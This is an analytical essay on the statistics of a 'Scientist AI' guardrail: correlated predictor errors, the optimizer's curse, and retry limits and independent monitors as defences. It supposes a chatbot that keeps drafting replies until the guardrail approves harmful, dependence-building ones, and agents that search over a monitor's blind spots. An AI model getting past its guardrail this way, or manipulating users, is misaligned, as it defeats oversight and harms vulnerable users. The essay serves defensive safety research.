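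### Why matching mistakes should be rare

Bengio and colleagues compare a harm that is hard to bring about to a needle in a haystack. Finding it reliably takes a signal that shows when the search is getting closer, and consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that signal. Without it, a predictor's errors would have to fall on the right questions by luck to cause such a harm. They would also have to be underestimates of risk, since overestimates only make the guardrail stricter. And they could not be widespread, because that would put the predictor in a loss band further from the posterior.

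An appendix to the 2026 paper describes this geometrically, treating each question as one dimension of a space and a predictor's errors as an arrow. In the simplest case, the arrows for predictors in a loss band all have the same length and are equally likely to point in any direction. If 100 of 10,000 questions matter for a particular harm, then on average 1% of a predictor's squared error falls on them. If a predictor becomes dangerous when that share reaches 5%, then by the appendix's formula at most about 2 in 10⁹⁰ predictors in the band are dangerous.

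The general bound has four terms. For predictors in a given loss band at a given step of training,

chance of being dangerous ≤ exp(localisation + distortion + pattern count − sparsity)

| Term | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | How well features that affect training, such as the size of the gradients, pick out the dangerous predictors | 50 |
| Distortion | How much more common dangerous predictors are among the starting networks than in an even spread | 10 |
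| Pattern count | The logarithm of the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm | 100 |
| Sparsity | How rare each of those patterns is in an even spread | 206 |

With these values, the limit is exp(−46), or about 10⁻²⁰. Bengio and colleagues expect localisation and pattern count to depend on the number of mistakes needed to cause the harm, rather than on the much larger number of possible questions. If so, sparsity would outweigh both, but the paper does not prove this.

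### Ten thousand mistakes or one

The paper illustrates the argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. In the example, the chatbot severely damages the mental health of many initially healthy users by making each one gradually more vulnerable. For this to happen with 100 users and 100 critical turns in each conversation, the guardrail has to misjudge 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

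Bengio and colleagues add that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the tiny result comes almost entirely from assuming independence. The table holds the 1% fixed and varies only the number of separate causes behind the 10,000 mistakes.

| Separate causes | Chance that the guardrail misjudges every turn |
|---|---|
| 10,000, one for each turn | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
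| 100, one for each user | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 1% |

In every row, the guardrail has a 1% chance of misjudging any given turn, so measuring that rate would not show which row applies. If there is a 1% chance of one blind spot that covers all the turns, the guardrail has at least a 1% chance of misjudging all of them, even if its other errors are independent.

LawZero could reply that a blind spot this wide is easy to find. A predictor that is wrong about all 10,000 turns would fail on any small sample of them, whereas one with scattered errors would pass most small tests. This is a good reply for dangers that testers already know about. To test for gradual influence over many conversations, testers would first have to think of the danger and then decide which turns the guardrail should have stopped.

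### What errors can have in common

If one language model scores every theory, its likelihood errors have a common cause. A model that fails to distinguish harm from reported harm, or that tends to excuse the user, will make the same mistake wherever the issue comes up.

A predictor trained from scratch also reuses what it learns. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they argue that one shared representation of a statement is the most efficient way to explain many kinds of evidence. Sharing should make the predictor more accurate, but an error in the shared representation affects every answer that uses it. The predictor may therefore have far fewer independent ways to err than there are questions.

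Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured one such shared error. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the switch typically came at about two million. This tendency affects almost every question, but it explains only about 17% of the variation in the errors that a model repeats on each question. The experiment could not identify the sources of the rest.

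The appendix adds another caveat about "flat directions" of the loss, which are changes to a predictor's answers that hardly affect its loss. In the example with 10,000 questions, suppose the loss gives errors on the 100 harm-related questions only a hundredth of the normal weight. Predictors in the same band can then make much larger errors on those questions, and the questions' typical share of the squared error rises from 1% to about 50%. Almost every predictor in the band would exceed the 5% mark, so the sparsity term would be close to zero.

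To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to the questions the guardrail depends on. That helps with errors the loss can detect, but not with errors in the learned likelihood, because those errors are part of the training target.

They also propose testing the claim that dangerous networks are rare by training networks from many independent random starts and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones, perhaps with methods from statistical physics. If one training run in 100 produces a wide blind spot, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 runs. The test could expose a fairly common blind spot, but it could never confirm a figure like 10⁻²⁰. Researchers would also have to vary the language model that supplies the likelihoods, because otherwise every run would contain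 the same misreadings.

### The best score is usually too high

Independent errors also cause problems when a search selects the highest score. Suppose a million theories explain the data equally well, and a language model scores each with independent random noise of one nat. The noise averages zero, but the highest score will be about 4.9 nats too high, which makes that theory look about 130 times as probable as it should. If one theory really were 3 nats better than all the others, it would still fail to get the top score about 96% of the time.

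*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that option's value is more likely to have been overestimated. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post by lukeprog, when the options are equally valuable, the expected disappointment is about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors with three options and about 2 times with 30.

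*Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good and shrinks as their true values move apart. For Scientist AI, the problem is therefore greatest where the evidence separates the theories least.

Selection also favours theories with the noisiest scores. Among just 1,000 theories with noise of two nats, the top score is about 6.5 nats too high, enough to beat the best of the million. If scores are noisier for unfamiliar theories, a search for the highest score will tend to return one of them.

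Scientist AI is partly protected because it is designed to average over theories rather than pick one. In an average over all million theories, the top theory gets only about 0.008% of the weight, so its inflated score hardly affects the result. The protection weakens if limited computing power forces the system to search for a few high-scoring theories and ignore the rest.

Selection can make a guardrail too strict or too lenient, depending on what is selected for. The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from the cautious set. If that set contains 1,000 theories that all really imply a 1% risk, and each estimate has noise of one nat, the highest estimate will be about 26%. The guardrail would block a fairly safe action.

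Developers can cause the opposite error without meaning to. They might try 20 versions of a guardrail and keep the one that blocks the fewest actions, because users complain about refusals. If the versions differ only through errors of about one nat in their risk estimates, the chosen version will underestimate risks by a factor of about 6.5, so a real risk of 10% would look like 1.5%. The ban on selecting a predictor for its consequences arguably covers this choice, but it would also have to cover the choice of language model.

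Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as uncertain and using Bayes' rule to pull it towards a prior expectation. If the theories' true scores vary by one nat and the noise is also one nat, this halves every estimated lead. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, which is again hard to know for a language-model scorer.

### An agent that keeps proposing

The same statistics apply to a guardrail when an agent can make repeated proposals. If the guardrail wrongly approves 0.1% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in n dangerous proposals is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% after 10 proposals, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

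Even an agent that isn't hostile can end up searching over the guardrail's errors if it prefers an action that happens to be dangerous, perhaps because that action finishes a task sooner, and tries another version after each refusal. If a safe action would work just as well, the guardrail will probably approve one early and the search will end.

Repeating the same question is not a new try, because the predictor always gives the same answer. The agent has to change its proposal enough to change the guardrail's error. If one blind spot covers all versions of the proposal or none, 1,000 tries are no more dangerous than one. A common cause of errors therefore lowers the risk when a single mistake is enough for harm, but raises it when harm requires every check to fail.

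Repeated proposals also undermine the chatbot calculation, even if the predictor's errors are independent. The calculation gives 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ by assuming one harmful reply per turn. If the chatbot instead drafts several and sends the first one the guardrail approves, each draft still has a 1% chance of approval, so the chance that a harmful reply gets through in a given turn rises with the number of drafts.

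| Harmful drafts allowed per turn | Chance that at least one passes | Chance of success on all 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 9.6% | About 10⁻¹⁰¹⁹⁵ |
| 100 | 63% | About 10⁻¹⁹⁷⁹ |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 65% |

With no limit on drafts, the chatbot needs an average of 100 per turn, or a million in total, which a computer can easily generate. The predictor's errors remain scattered, but the chatbot coordinates them by using only those that help. If replies that make users dependent also prolong the conversation, the chatbot might do this simply because its developers trained it to keep people talking.

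The theorem doesn't cover adversarial questions, but one of the predictor's main intended uses is supervising agents. In LawZero's press release, research director Iulian Serban calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The error rate that developers measure on ordinary proposals may also be lower than the error rate in this use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that neural networks can be unreliable on inputs designed to mislead them.

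### Fewer tries and second opinions

The simplest defence is to limit retries. After three refusals, for example, the system could stop the agent and call a person. If the guardrail misses 0.1% of dangerous proposals, an agent that makes three has only a 0.3% chance of getting one approved. The limit can also cause few unnecessary stops. If the guardrail wrongly refuses 20% of safe actions, independently each time, it will refuse three in a row less than 1% of the time.

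A limit is especially effective against harms that need many approvals. In the chatbot example, cutting drafts from 1,000 to 100 per turn reduces the chance of success from 65% to almost nothing. For harms that need only one approval, the limit has to apply to all agents together. If 1,000 agents each make three dangerous proposals, the chance of at least one miss is 95%.

The fixed budget of acceptable risk that Bengio and colleagues suggest for each deployment gives less protection here. The guardrail misses a dangerous action because it underestimates the risk, so the action uses up little of the budget.

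Another defence is to rescore the top theory with a second estimator. If its errors are independent of the first's, its score for that theory will not be inflated, however many theories were compared. Similarly, two independent guardrails that each miss 0.1% of dangerous actions would both miss only one in a million. Over 1,000 dangerous actions, the chance of missing at least one would fall from 63% with one guardrail to 0.1% with two. But if the second guardrail misses half of what the first one misses, the chance is still 39%.

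Language models' errors seem to be far from independent. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged 30 answers from the same model, the error fell by a median of only 1.7%. Averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. About 91% of the variation in a model's errors came from mistakes it repeated whenever it saw the same question. Debate made the answers agree much more closely but left these repeated mistakes in place.

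Using a different model helped more, but errors in answers from different models still had a correlation of 0.59. If scores for theories behaved the same way, rescoring the top theory with the same model would leave about 4.4 of the 4.9 nats of inflation. Rescoring it with a different model would leave about 2.9 nats, which is a factor of 18. These were fairly small models doing a different task, so the figures are only a rough guide.

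Studies of other tasks also find shared errors:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
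- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

The link with accuracy is a problem for this defence, because developers who choose the two most accurate models as scorers may also be choosing two that make the same mistakes. A check that does not depend on a language model is more likely to make different mistakes.

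*AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) places the predictor inside a wider system of such checks. Before an important action, ordinary software verifies the agent's permissions and target, and independent verifiers examine the action. The system can then allow it, add restrictions, ask for a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. This seems the strongest of the replies, since a permission check stays just as strict when a language model misreads a theory. But asking for a revised plan gives the agent another try, so it should count toward the limit on retries.

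Lu and Bengio also describe a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to a person or a separate control. The monitor never responds to the agent, so the agent cannot use its verdicts to learn which proposals the monitor would miss. A search against the guardrail would then exploit the monitor's errors only where they overlap with the guardrail's.
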